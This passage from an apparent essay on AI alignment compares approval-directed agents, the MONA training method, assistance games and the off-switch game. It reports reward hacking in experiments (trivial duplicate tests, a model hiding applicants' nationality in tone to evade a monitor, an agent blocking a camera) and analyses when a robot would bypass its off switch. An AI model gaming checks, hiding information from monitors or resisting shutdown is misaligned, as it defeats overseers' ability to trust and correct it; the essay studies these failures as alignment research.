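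The first of these premises is plausible when the improvement is in skill. A hurried health officer would probably approve of an overseer just like her but with more time and a team of statisticians. She has less reason to approve when a stronger overseer would overrule her on something she feels sure about. If she is convinced that the ban is right, and the agent predicts that a wiser panel would reject it, handing over to the panel looks like a mistake to her, and she would also be giving up power.

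Christiano replies that although the overseer changes, "the overseer's values" do not. If so, the officer can hand over without fear that her successor will care about different things. But then the process converges on a much better informed version of whatever she valued at the start. An ancient Greek overseer would approve a series of more capable successors, all devoted to glorious deaths in battle. Christiano's premise is easiest to believe when nobody's values change, but CEV was meant to let them change.

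The second premise is harder to test. Picking a good proposal may be easier than writing one, but here the overseer has to pick a good judge of proposals. She can compare the new overseer's ratings with her own on questions where she is confident, but those are the questions on which she needs the least help. On the others, she may see only that the new ratings come with persuasive reasons, which the people who judged arguments about film reviews in Ought's experiment also had.

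Suppose that a sound overseer has a 95% chance of approving a sound successor. If an unsound overseer never approves a sound one, the 20th successor has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of being sound, and the chance keeps falling with each further replacement. If an unsound overseer instead has a 20% chance of approving a sound one, the chance settles at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), or 80%. So overseers need to be good at recognizing improvements and to keep some of that ability after they have gone wrong. An overseer that is mistaken about statistics may keep it, but one with distorted values will tend to regard the distortion as an improvement.

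### Lock-in and graceful failure

Christiano also has an argument for approval-direction that doesn't depend on convergence, which is that it commits the designers to very little. A goal-directed machine with the wrong goal may never correct it, and he adds that designers might also lock in bad starting beliefs, a bad theory of decision-making or a bad attitude towards infinity. An approval-directed agent needs no general policy on, say, tiny chances of enormous payoffs, because if such a choice comes up, it does what the overseer would most approve of. It can also look for flaws in its own design and, if its present overseer approves, replace its methods of reasoning and deciding, or even the overseer.

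The choice of the first overseer is therefore less permanent than a written goal, but it can still do harm, because the officer could fix her worst mistakes only if she would recognize them as mistakes when asked.

Christiano also claims that approval-direction fails gracefully. In his example, an apathetic overseer evaluates actions only superficially, so the agent does sloppy work until somebody notices and corrects the problem. A goal-directed machine with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, would have a reason to hide the fault. Christiano also thinks that if the agent is cleverer than anyone expected, the only drawback is that it can't use all its intelligence, because the overseer wouldn't appreciate its best plans.

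He allows one exception, that nobody will quickly notice the mistake if the overseer approves of actions that conceal it, but this exception may be larger than he suggests. A superficial overseer is more likely to give a high rating to a tidy report that leaves out the bad news, because she prefers how it looks. The agent takes whichever action she would rate highest, so it can end up concealing bad news even if she doesn't want it to.

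### Exploiting errors in the ratings

How often such errors cause trouble depends on how many actions the agent considers. Suppose the overseer badly misjudges one action in a million and would rate it a perfect 1, while the best action she judges correctly gets 0.95. An agent that considers 100 actions has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a misjudged one. An agent that considers ten million will almost certainly find at least one, and will choose it over any good action. So a weak agent may fail gracefully even if a stronger one with the same overseer would not.

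Christiano's answer is to make the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too, including what to calculate and which options to consider. If the agent made these decisions simply to find the highest-rated action, it would have a goal after all, and it might exploit errors in the ratings to achieve it. Under his proposal, it would instead perform each step of its reasoning because the overseer would rate that step highly. She wouldn't approve of looking for actions that fool her, so the agent wouldn't look for them.

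Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* records a doubt about whether this proposal supplies a mathematical alternative to maximization. If the agent doesn't simply take the highest-scoring action, because the overseer disapproves of choosing that way, someone needs to explain how it chooses instead. Otherwise the design may turn out to be maximization again, with the same problems.

Approval also can't govern every step. A computer moves data between registers because that is the next instruction. If it first had to work out whether the overseer approved, it would have to move more data to find out, and those moves would need approval too. Christiano replies that goal-directed programs have the same regress and end it the same way, with instructions and rules of thumb that somebody chose because they tend to work. This answers the regress, but the agent's behavior then depends on where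 the rules of thumb come from. The overseer can inspect rules that a programmer writes, but training that rewards high ratings may produce rules for getting high ratings that nobody would approve of.

He accepts that the proposal would fail if developers made AI by searching through possible agents, treating each as a black box and keeping those that behave intelligently. They would have little control over what the agents aim at internally. An agent that earns high approval in tests needn't seek approval elsewhere, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction and people still use contraception. In 2014 he thought such a search was unlikely to produce whole agents, though it might well produce components. Developers now train whole language models by adjusting them according to how they behave, with only limited insight into the reasoning that results. This isn't exactly the search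 he described, but it also gives developers little control over internal aims. He had already said that probably the most important question to follow up was how to build an intelligent approval-directed agent with no goal-directed behaviour inside.

### MONA: approval without a long horizon

Farquhar and colleagues put part of the idea into practice in a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). They cite Christiano's essay as describing a similar target. Their method is meant to stop *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want. They focus on hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to collect a false reward later.

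Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. At step i it favours the action with the highest

rᵢ + E[rᵢ₊₁ + rᵢ₊₂ + …].

MONA drops everything after the current step and adds an approval term:

rᵢ + Aᵢ.

Here Aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Any foresight that training gives the agent comes from this estimate. If she doesn't see why disabling the sensor would help, training doesn't reward the agent for disabling it. She only has to rate the first step of the hack lower than an ordinary action, even if she doesn't recognize the hack, and Lindner told Filan that such steps usually look strange.

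MONA's designers tested it in three settings. In one, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check that they were thorough. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model answered a list-sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less of the reward measured in training, but its code did better on high-quality tests that the model had never seen.

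Filan was not convinced that short-sightedness alone explained this. If the rater had judged only correctness, ten trivial tests would have scored as well as ten thorough ones, and nothing in MONA would have discouraged the trivial ones. Lindner agreed that the rater probably had some preference for thorough tests, and said that the team hadn't run a version without it. He thought that preference made the experiment more realistic, because a human rater would also find ten identical tests odd. That seems fair, but the result then depends on an overseer with reasonable instincts about what looks suspicious.

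The loan experiment is closer to a question of values. The model first summarizes a loan application for a decision-maker, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalizes any hint of nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicts the "correct" decision, while income and expenses predict it 70% of the time. A right decision scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

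The model given ordinary training scored well above 0.4 without setting off the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality by tone. Of two teachers with identical finances, it described the Welsh one as having a very low debt-to-income ratio and the English one as having very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the decisions changed too. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made almost no difference to its decisions. In one run the team accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model given ordinary training still hid it in the tone, so the hiding was not simply a response to the monitor.

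The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then scores by pushing both in. An agent trained with MONA pushed in only one box, and MONA also removed the trick from an agent that had always used it at the start of training. Approval mattered here more for ability than for safety, since short-sighted agents without any approval term avoided the trick but failed at the task unless the researchers let them plan further ahead.

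MONA's approval came from another model or a formula, whereas Christiano's agent relies on a prediction of what a person would think after hours of consideration. MONA also trains the agent to get high approval, so it doesn't achieve the internal approval-direction that Christiano hoped would prevent exploitation. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent still has an incentive to manipulate its rater within a single step. For example, it could flatter the rater or write code that lists the expected test answers, and such code sometimes appeared in the programming experiment.

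### When approval depends on results

Some of Christiano's ways of raising the limit on ability weaken this protection. He wanted the overseer to have powerful helpers and hindsight. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in the loan experiment. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let that copy decide the loan, and used the result as the approval, instead of asking a rater whether the summary looked good. The hidden signals came back, because slanted summaries led the copy to better-scoring decisions.

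They arrange possible overseers on a scale. At the safe end, an overseer approves an action only if she could use it to finish the task herself. The next overseer judges whether the action will be useful to the agent, and they expect this will often be the right choice. Further along, she consults a prediction market or a research team, then runs simulations. At the far end, she waits to see what happens and bases her approval on the outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again. A prediction market could fail on the loans because traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would see the forecast and approve without learning why the score would be high.

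An overseer can make the same mistake when she imagines an action's results. Filan raised an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo about an AI that is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book selling well, and approves, without realizing that the book will be propaganda. Filan concluded that the danger arises only when she foresees the good result but not how it comes about. Suppose the health officer's agent proposes paying a contractor for every fall in recorded overdose deaths. The officer may correctly predict that the figure will fall without foreseeing that the contractor will persuade doctors to record other causes of death.

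Lindner granted that an agent that was already scheming could exploit this, but thought training was much less likely to produce one. He couldn't think of many realistic cases in which someone predicts a result well but overlooks a bad way of reaching it. The contractor example seems realistic enough, as does Filan's example of a company that makes good profits by sketchy means. People delegate work because they don't want to follow every step. An overseer could refuse to approve any result whose steps she can't trace, but she would then reject a lot of useful work.

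### The cost in performance

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder until they saw how the game went. An agent whose foresight comes from human approval would have had difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes they considered limited. They see it as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

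Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example was less damaging than it looks. Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so a panel of strong players might have approved of it after some discussion. Filan proposed training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected that a program trained this way could become significantly superhuman. The experiment would be useful because Go has a definite winner and the result would show how much an agent gains from an overseer who can judge better than she can play.

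A small follow-up tested the method with a less reliable overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, first reanalysed the original team's released data. In that data, ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval never did and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced perfect approval with simple models trained on examples to tell intended behaviour from hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time.

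This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because, as Heath also points out, an agent that mostly fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat. His agents also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations had a single run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring back the hacking. Either way, the near-perfect figure came from approval that the researchers calculated from an ideal way of playing, and nobody can calculate such approval for a health officer.

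### What approval-direction keeps of CEV

Of CEV's features, approval-direction best preserves the procedure's ability to revise itself. The agent can change its reasoning, its rules and its overseer without waiting for a fault to become serious. However, the present overseer decides on these changes, rather than humanity's extrapolated wishes as under CEV, and may prefer to keep the current arrangement.

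It keeps much of *more knowledge*, because the agent predicts how the overseer would rate an action if she understood the situation. An agent that knows the diamond is in box B can predict that Fred would prefer box B if he knew this too. Knowledge that the overseer couldn't absorb in a few hours is lost, even if the agent has it. *Better thinking* is also limited to a few hours for each small decision. That may add up to a great deal of thought, but it doesn't include anything like CEV's fifty years of growing up.

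*Counting everyone* and *growth together with others* depend on who the overseer is and whom she talks to. If the city appoints a council instead of one officer, the agent predicts the council's ratings, and its members may change one another's minds. The definition doesn't require a council, or require the officer to care what drug users want.

Approval-direction mostly loses *self-chosen growth*. Christiano wants the overseer's hypothetical reflection to resemble a few ordinary hours at a desk, so that it stays close to real life. That leaves little room for people to become who they wished they were. After an afternoon's thought, Fred may still rate killing Steve above letting him go. An agent that serves Fred would then have to predict that rating and act on it, unless Fred had already approved an overseer who doesn't share his hatred.

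## Assistance games: learning a principal's preferences by cooperating

An approval-directed agent takes its overseer's considered rating as final, whereas the machine in an assistance game tries to achieve what its principal wants and treats whatever she says or does only as evidence of that. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined this as a game between a human principal and a robot. Both earn the same reward, but only the principal knows what it depends on.

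### The game

At each step, both players see the current state of the world, s, and choose actions aᴴ (the human's) and aᴿ (the robot's) from their own sets of possible actions. They also see what the other chose. A rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) gives the probability of each next state s′, and both players receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The parameter θ represents the principal's preferences. It comes from a set Θ of possible preferences and stays the same throughout the game. The principal observes θ at the start, while the robot has only a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible θ. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected total

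E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)],

where γ is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Nobody has to tell the principal to teach or the robot to learn. They do so when it raises the reward they share.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the older approach, a machine watches someone, infers which reward function her behaviour maximizes, and then maximizes that function itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that learned this way from watching someone get her morning coffee might try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot aims to maximize the principal's reward, so it would make coffee for her instead.

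The older approach also assumes that the person acts as though no robot were watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A better teacher would show the robot where the spare coffee is and explain what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate. The robot might ask what the steam button does, or make a few undrinkable cups for practice. All this takes extra time now but helps later, so it makes sense only if learning and acting are parts of one problem.

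Games in which players have different information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. Here the only private information is θ, the principal's preferences, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator who doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator chooses the robot's action and gives the principal a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. Her action then reveals something about θ. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker who can't see the whole state. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so with |S| world states and |Θ| possible preferences, there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. The robot only has to keep track of s and its current probabilities for θ.

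The coordinator still has many rules to choose from. With three actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the principal has full information. The method also works with principals who are not perfectly rational.

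### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with a game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The principal first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

If the principal were working alone, she would make two clips whenever 2θ is greater than 1, which means whenever θ is above 0.5. But her choice also tells the robot what to make. Suppose it responds to two clips with 90 clips, to two staples with 90 staples, and to one of each with 50 of each. The totals are then:

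- two clips: 2θ + 90θ = 92θ
- one of each: 1 + 50 = 51
- two staples: 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ)

She should make two clips only if 92θ is greater than 51, which means θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. By the same reasoning, she should make two staples only if θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. At θ = 0.52, making one of each gives her 0.04 less than making two clips (1 instead of 1.04), but the robot then makes supplies worth 3.2 more to her (50 instead of the 46.8 she would get from 90 clips).

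The robot's responses are also optimal. If it sees two clips, it can infer that θ lies between 0.554 and 1, with an average of about 0.777. Ninety clips are then worth about 69.9 on average, compared with 50 for the mixed batch. If it sees one of each, the average θ is 0.5, so 90 clips would be worth only 45 on average. Neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because it matters only when the principal is nearly indifferent. In the same paper, the benefit was clearer in simulations of a robot learning to navigate a grid. A demonstrator who acted as an expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who was teaching visited other good areas too, and the robot did better afterwards.

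In these examples, the principal's strategy suits the way the robot learns. The coordinator solution makes the stronger assumption that both players agree on their strategies in advance, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality".

### Building a house without seeing the plan

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Researchers had previously solved only games with fewer than 20. In their game, a person and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. The plan of the house is θ, and only the person can see it. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to the structure and lose 1 for each incorrect change. The assistant can dig a foundation while knowing very little about the plan, but it needs to know much more to add the decorations.

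A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

The AssistanceZero method extends AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. A neural network predicts which type of block the person's plan puts in each position and what the person will do next. A separate tree search then uses these predictions to choose the assistant's action. Working with a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%.

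Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people each build one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player, in random order. They rated the expert's helpfulness at 4.0 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the imitating assistant's at 1.7. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often broke the rest itself.

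This is good evidence that a machine can cooperate with real people under great uncertainty about their goal. But the researchers gave each person the plan, so θ was definite and they could score every block against it. Nobody has a plan like this for what a city's residents want done about a drug.

Assistance games have an important advantage over approval-direction. A superficial overseer may reward an agent for concealing bad news, whereas in an assistance game the reward depends on θ, so deceiving the principal earns nothing in itself. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models this way. For instance, a coding assistant might earn its reward from tests that the user can't see, which would give it a reason to look for bugs she would miss. But somebody has to write those tests, and the assistant could exploit any mistakes in them.

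### Learning to cooperate quickly

Two papers from July 2026 examine how efficiently the players can learn to understand each other. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with many short rounds. In each round, the principal sees the current θ and acts, and the assistant responds to her action. The players begin without a shared code, so each has to learn what the other's actions mean.

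The assistant's strategy works like a menu that lists a response to each of the principal's actions, and she chooses the entry that best suits her θ. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies, too many to check. Adding an entry never makes the menu worse, but each new entry tends to add less. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use these diminishing returns to find efficient algorithms that approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward from the best fixed pair of strategies.

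This fraction is common in problems with diminishing returns. In the simplest ones, each of M steps closes at least 1/M of the remaining gap to the best solution, so at most (1 − 1/M)ᴹ of the original gap remains after all M steps, and this approaches 1/e as M grows. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized methods exist for a large class of problems most computer scientists believe are hard. This limit applies to the worst case, so many actual pairs could do much better.

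Two assumptions make this result less useful for questions of value. The first is that the assistant sees the reward after each round, but nobody could give it the true reward for a drug policy. The second is that any changes in preferences follow a sequence fixed before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can affect what the principal comes to want. The paper proves that learning faces fundamental limits when later preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as people's often do.

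Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games in which a single action can reveal the principal's goal. In their example, a human and a robot each add one block to a structure. One possible target ("wide") needs two more blocks at the side, and the other ("tall") needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block at the side.

Suppose the robot assumes that she acts as though she were alone, and starts with probability b that she wants the wide shape. Someone building the wide shape would always place a block at the side, while someone building the tall one could start with either block and would place it at the side half the time. The robot's new probability for the wide shape is therefore

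b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 1/4, this gives 0.4. The robot still assigns a higher probability to the tall shape, so it adds a block on top, which ruins the wide shape. Placing her own block on top would also have ruined it. Whenever b is below 1/3, she has no way to get the wide shape.

A robot that expects her to teach would instead reason that if she wanted the tall shape, she would have placed her block on top to make her goal clear. Since she placed it at the side, the robot would infer that she wants the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible play if every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The paperclip game doesn't meet the first condition, since θ can take infinitely many values and the principal has only three actions.

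The robot's inference also depends on whether she is really teaching. If b is 1/4 and she acts as though she were alone, the robot that expects teaching builds the wrong shape (1 − 1/4)/2 = 37.5% of the time, compared with 25% for the simpler robot. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised this worry, but reply that a robot that expects teaching responds more to what people do, which gives people more control. Their reply seems right for someone who knows the code, but it is less reassuring for city residents, who may not know that the assistant treats their ordinary choices as signals.

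### Present wants or wants after reflection

In Minecraft, θ is a plan, but the definition allows anything that determines a reward. Whether an assistance game can substitute for CEV depends on what designers take θ to mean when the AI is helping a person live their life.

If θ represents what she wants now, she may know it well enough to teach it, but the machine will serve her present wants with all their faults. The basic game can't represent even Fred's simple mistake about which box contains the diamond, because it assumes that the principal sees the whole state of the world. A robot that took this assumption literally would conclude from Fred's request for box A that he prefers whatever is in it to a diamond. To give him box B, the robot needs a model in which people can have false beliefs.

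If θ represents what the principal would want after reflection, serving it would come much closer to CEV. But the game assumes that she observes θ, and nobody observes what they would want after fifty more years of growing up. She can offer only her present opinions as clues. The robot would have to infer from them what she would come to want, which is the extrapolation that nobody knows how to compute. This changes the game substantially, because the principal would no longer have the knowledge she is supposed to teach.

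### Preferences and mistakes

Whichever meaning designers choose, the robot has to infer θ from behaviour, and people often act against their own preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of observation can separate people's preferences from their mistakes. They suppose the robot already knows a person's policy π (what she would do in every situation). It tries to explain π by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all her biases. An explanation fits if p(R) = π.

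Any reward function can explain a person's behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. A drug user who buys the drug every Friday may be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what he does. He may want nothing at all and have a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward. Or he may hate everything he does and have a planner that always picks the worst option. All three explanations predict his behaviour perfectly, including any statement that he wishes he could stop.

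Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation that fits can be used to compute π, so it can't be much simpler than π. The three strange explanations consist of π and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

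A sensible explanation would also have to include details of the person's biases. In one experiment the paper describes, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to give the size of every such effect. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is only a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". But Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, more simply, that if (p, R) fits, then so does (−p, −R), where −p reverses the sign of any reward before applying p. This reversal adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't even use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

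The machine therefore needs what the paper calls normative assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want, which can't come from observation alone. In the original assistance game, the assumption is that the principal plays her part optimally. This lets the robot infer θ, but real people don't behave that way.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared real people with simulated people who chose nearly optimal actions. After three minutes, the simulated people had finished about 80% of a house, while real people had finished 25%. Assistants trained with these simulated people performed the worst of all those tested. The model the researchers chose combined planning with imitation of five real people over 18 recorded sessions, and it had built 26% after three minutes. The researchers could learn how people pursue a goal because they knew what the goal was, but no one has recordings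 labeled with the correct θ for a person's values.

A model of human error has to specify which behaviour counts as error and how large the error is. Suppose the drug gives the user 10 units of pleasure on Friday night and causes 15 units of harm the following week, and that he gives anything in the future half its proper weight. On Friday night, he compares 10 with 7.5 and takes the drug. On the previous Monday, when both the pleasure and the harm lie ahead, he compares 5 with 7.5 and resolves not to take it. A robot with this model would treat Friday's choice as the mistake and help him keep his resolution. But everything he says and does also fits a model in which, on Monday, he only says what his family wants to hear. A robot with that model would help him buy the drug.

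CEV would settle this by the user's own standards, whereas in an assistance game the designers settle it when they choose the model of error, possibly without noticing that they have made a moral decision.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge one another's preferences and irrationality, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions that a machine could be given. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong described a later plan to identify the internal models people use when they think and extract partial preferences from them. The interview also discusses reflective equilibrium and how to idealize the results. Idealizing them would bring back the idealized deliberation the game leaves out.

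### Whether a single θ exists

A deeper objection than the difficulty of finding θ is that people may have no single true utility function to find. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) bases this objection on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure. If Berlin is right, the assumption in an assistance game that θ determines a numerical reward is a false moral claim.

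A single number per option may not be enough to represent the health officer's preferences. Suppose she can't rank a ban against legal sale, because the ban saves lives and legal sale respects people's freedom. Adding a free clinic makes legal sale clearly better, but she still can't rank it against the ban. A utility function would have to give the ban the same value as legal sale both with and without the clinic. But legal sale must have a higher value with the clinic than without it, so no utility function fits her preferences. A robot that considers only utility functions would settle on one that roughly fits her behaviour and might become confident in it.

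Designers could let the robot represent incomplete rankings and discard only options that are worse in every respect. Spizzirri replies that the robot still has to choose among the rest, either by giving the values hidden weights, by choosing arbitrarily, or by asking a person every time, which is impractical at scale. This is a serious difficulty, but people face it too. An officer who can't rank the ban against legal sale still has to act, and either choice may be reasonable. The robot should at least avoid moving from legal sale with a clinic to the ban, and then from the ban to legal sale without a clinic. Each step would be permissible, but together they would leave the city with a policy the officer considers clearly worse than the one it started with.

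*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that people construct many of their preferences instead of looking them up. This fits evidence cited by Armstrong and Mindermann that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. If the officer forms a view about the clinic only when someone asks, she had no θ about clinics for the robot to discover, and its question helps to create the answer.

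Stuart Russell, who co-authored the original game, AssistanceZero and the 2026 paper on repeated rounds, has a reply to part of this. He told Noema, in *Human-Compatible AI*, that nobody he knows in the field believes there is a single universal set of human values to put into a machine. He thinks trying to give AI values and ethics would be dangerous folly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that people can't necessarily articulate their values, so designers should build machines that respond to those values "whatever they are". On this view, the machine has no moral outlook of its own and tries to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain about what they are.

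This is a good answer to the complaint that people disagree, because each principal can have a different θ, but it doesn't answer Spizzirri's point about conflicts within one person. A robot can respond to values "whatever they are" only if its set of possibilities, Θ, includes them, and in the standard game every member of Θ determines a utility function. Russell's uncertainty would have to cover the form of people's values as well as their content. Designers could try this, but they would also have to say what it means to serve someone whose values don't fit on one scale.

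### Which features remain

If the robot's model of the principal allows for false beliefs, assistance games preserve *more knowledge* very well, because the robot can use everything it knows about the world to serve the principal, including facts that HCH or approval-direction would lose. They preserve *better thinking* about means but not about ends. The robot may find a far better way to reduce overdoses than the officer could, but it has no reason to work out whether she would still want the same things after more thought, unless θ already represents her reflective wishes.

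*Self-chosen growth* is missing, because θ stays fixed in the original game and changes only for outside reasons in the 2026 version. Fred's hope of outgrowing his hatred becomes one more preference to weigh against the hatred, and its weight depends on the designers' model of error. *Growth together with others* is also missing, because the principal teaches the robot about herself but has nobody in the game to argue with. *Counting everyone* would require a game with more than one principal, which raises the problem of how to combine their preferences.

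The robot keeps revising its beliefs about θ, but it can't revise the form of the reward, its model of the principal, or Θ itself, so it falls short of CEV's *procedure that may revise itself*. If the principal's real values lie outside Θ, no evidence will lead the robot to them, and it may take her objections as evidence for another wrong θ. She would then have to stop the robot herself, and whether it would let her depends on how uncertain it still is about what she wants.

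## When a machine uncertain about values should defer

A robot in an assistance game decides whether to let its principal stop it based on what it expects to gain. It could resist even without a survival instinct because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) finds that for a robot to leave its off switch alone, it should be unsure what its principal wants and should treat her use of the switch as evidence of what she wants.

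### The off-switch game

The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the principal. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing her off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

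Acting at once is worth E[U] on average. If the robot waits and the principal is perfectly rational, she lets it act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the result is max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0.

Waiting is therefore never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

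Suppose the health officer's robot plans to text a warning about the drug to every resident. The message might prevent overdoses, or it might advertise the drug to people who had never heard of it. The robot considers every value from −40 to +60 equally likely for the message's utility U, so sending it immediately yields 10 on average. If the robot waits, the officer blocks the message in the 40% of cases where it would do harm. In the other 60%, the message yields 30 on average, so waiting yields 0.6 × 30 = 18 overall.

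The robot gains by waiting only because the officer's decision depends on U. If she tossed a coin, the message would go out half the time regardless of its value, and waiting would yield 5. A robot that treats the switch as a random hazard therefore has reason to disable it.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions two further assumptions. An AI might not value learning, and even one that does might not learn people's actual preferences.

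### When the officer makes mistakes

Now suppose the officer decides wrongly with probability p, whatever U is. If she were always wrong, she would block every useful message and allow every harmful one. The harmful ones average −20 and make up 40% of cases, so the result would be −8. With probability p of a mistake, waiting yields

18(1 − p) − 8p = 18 − 26p.

This is more than 10 only if p is below 8/26, or about 31%, so an uncertain robot will defer even to a fairly unreliable officer.

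Suppose the robot then studies earlier warnings and concludes that U is between 5 and 15. The average is still 10, so acting at once still yields 10. But the robot now sees no harm for the officer to prevent. She can only block a useful message by mistake, so waiting yields 10(1 − p). Waiting is as good as acting if she never makes a mistake, and worse otherwise. If she is wrong once in a hundred decisions, the robot expects 9.9 from waiting and 10 from bypassing her.

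Sometimes this is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They also analyse a more realistic principal, who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

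σ²S − |μ|C.

S measures how strongly her chance of approving the action rises with U, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks towards zero and the first term disappears, leaving only the loss. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that, when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot must have some uncertainty to keep its off switch.

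Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the extra uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Fully updated deference

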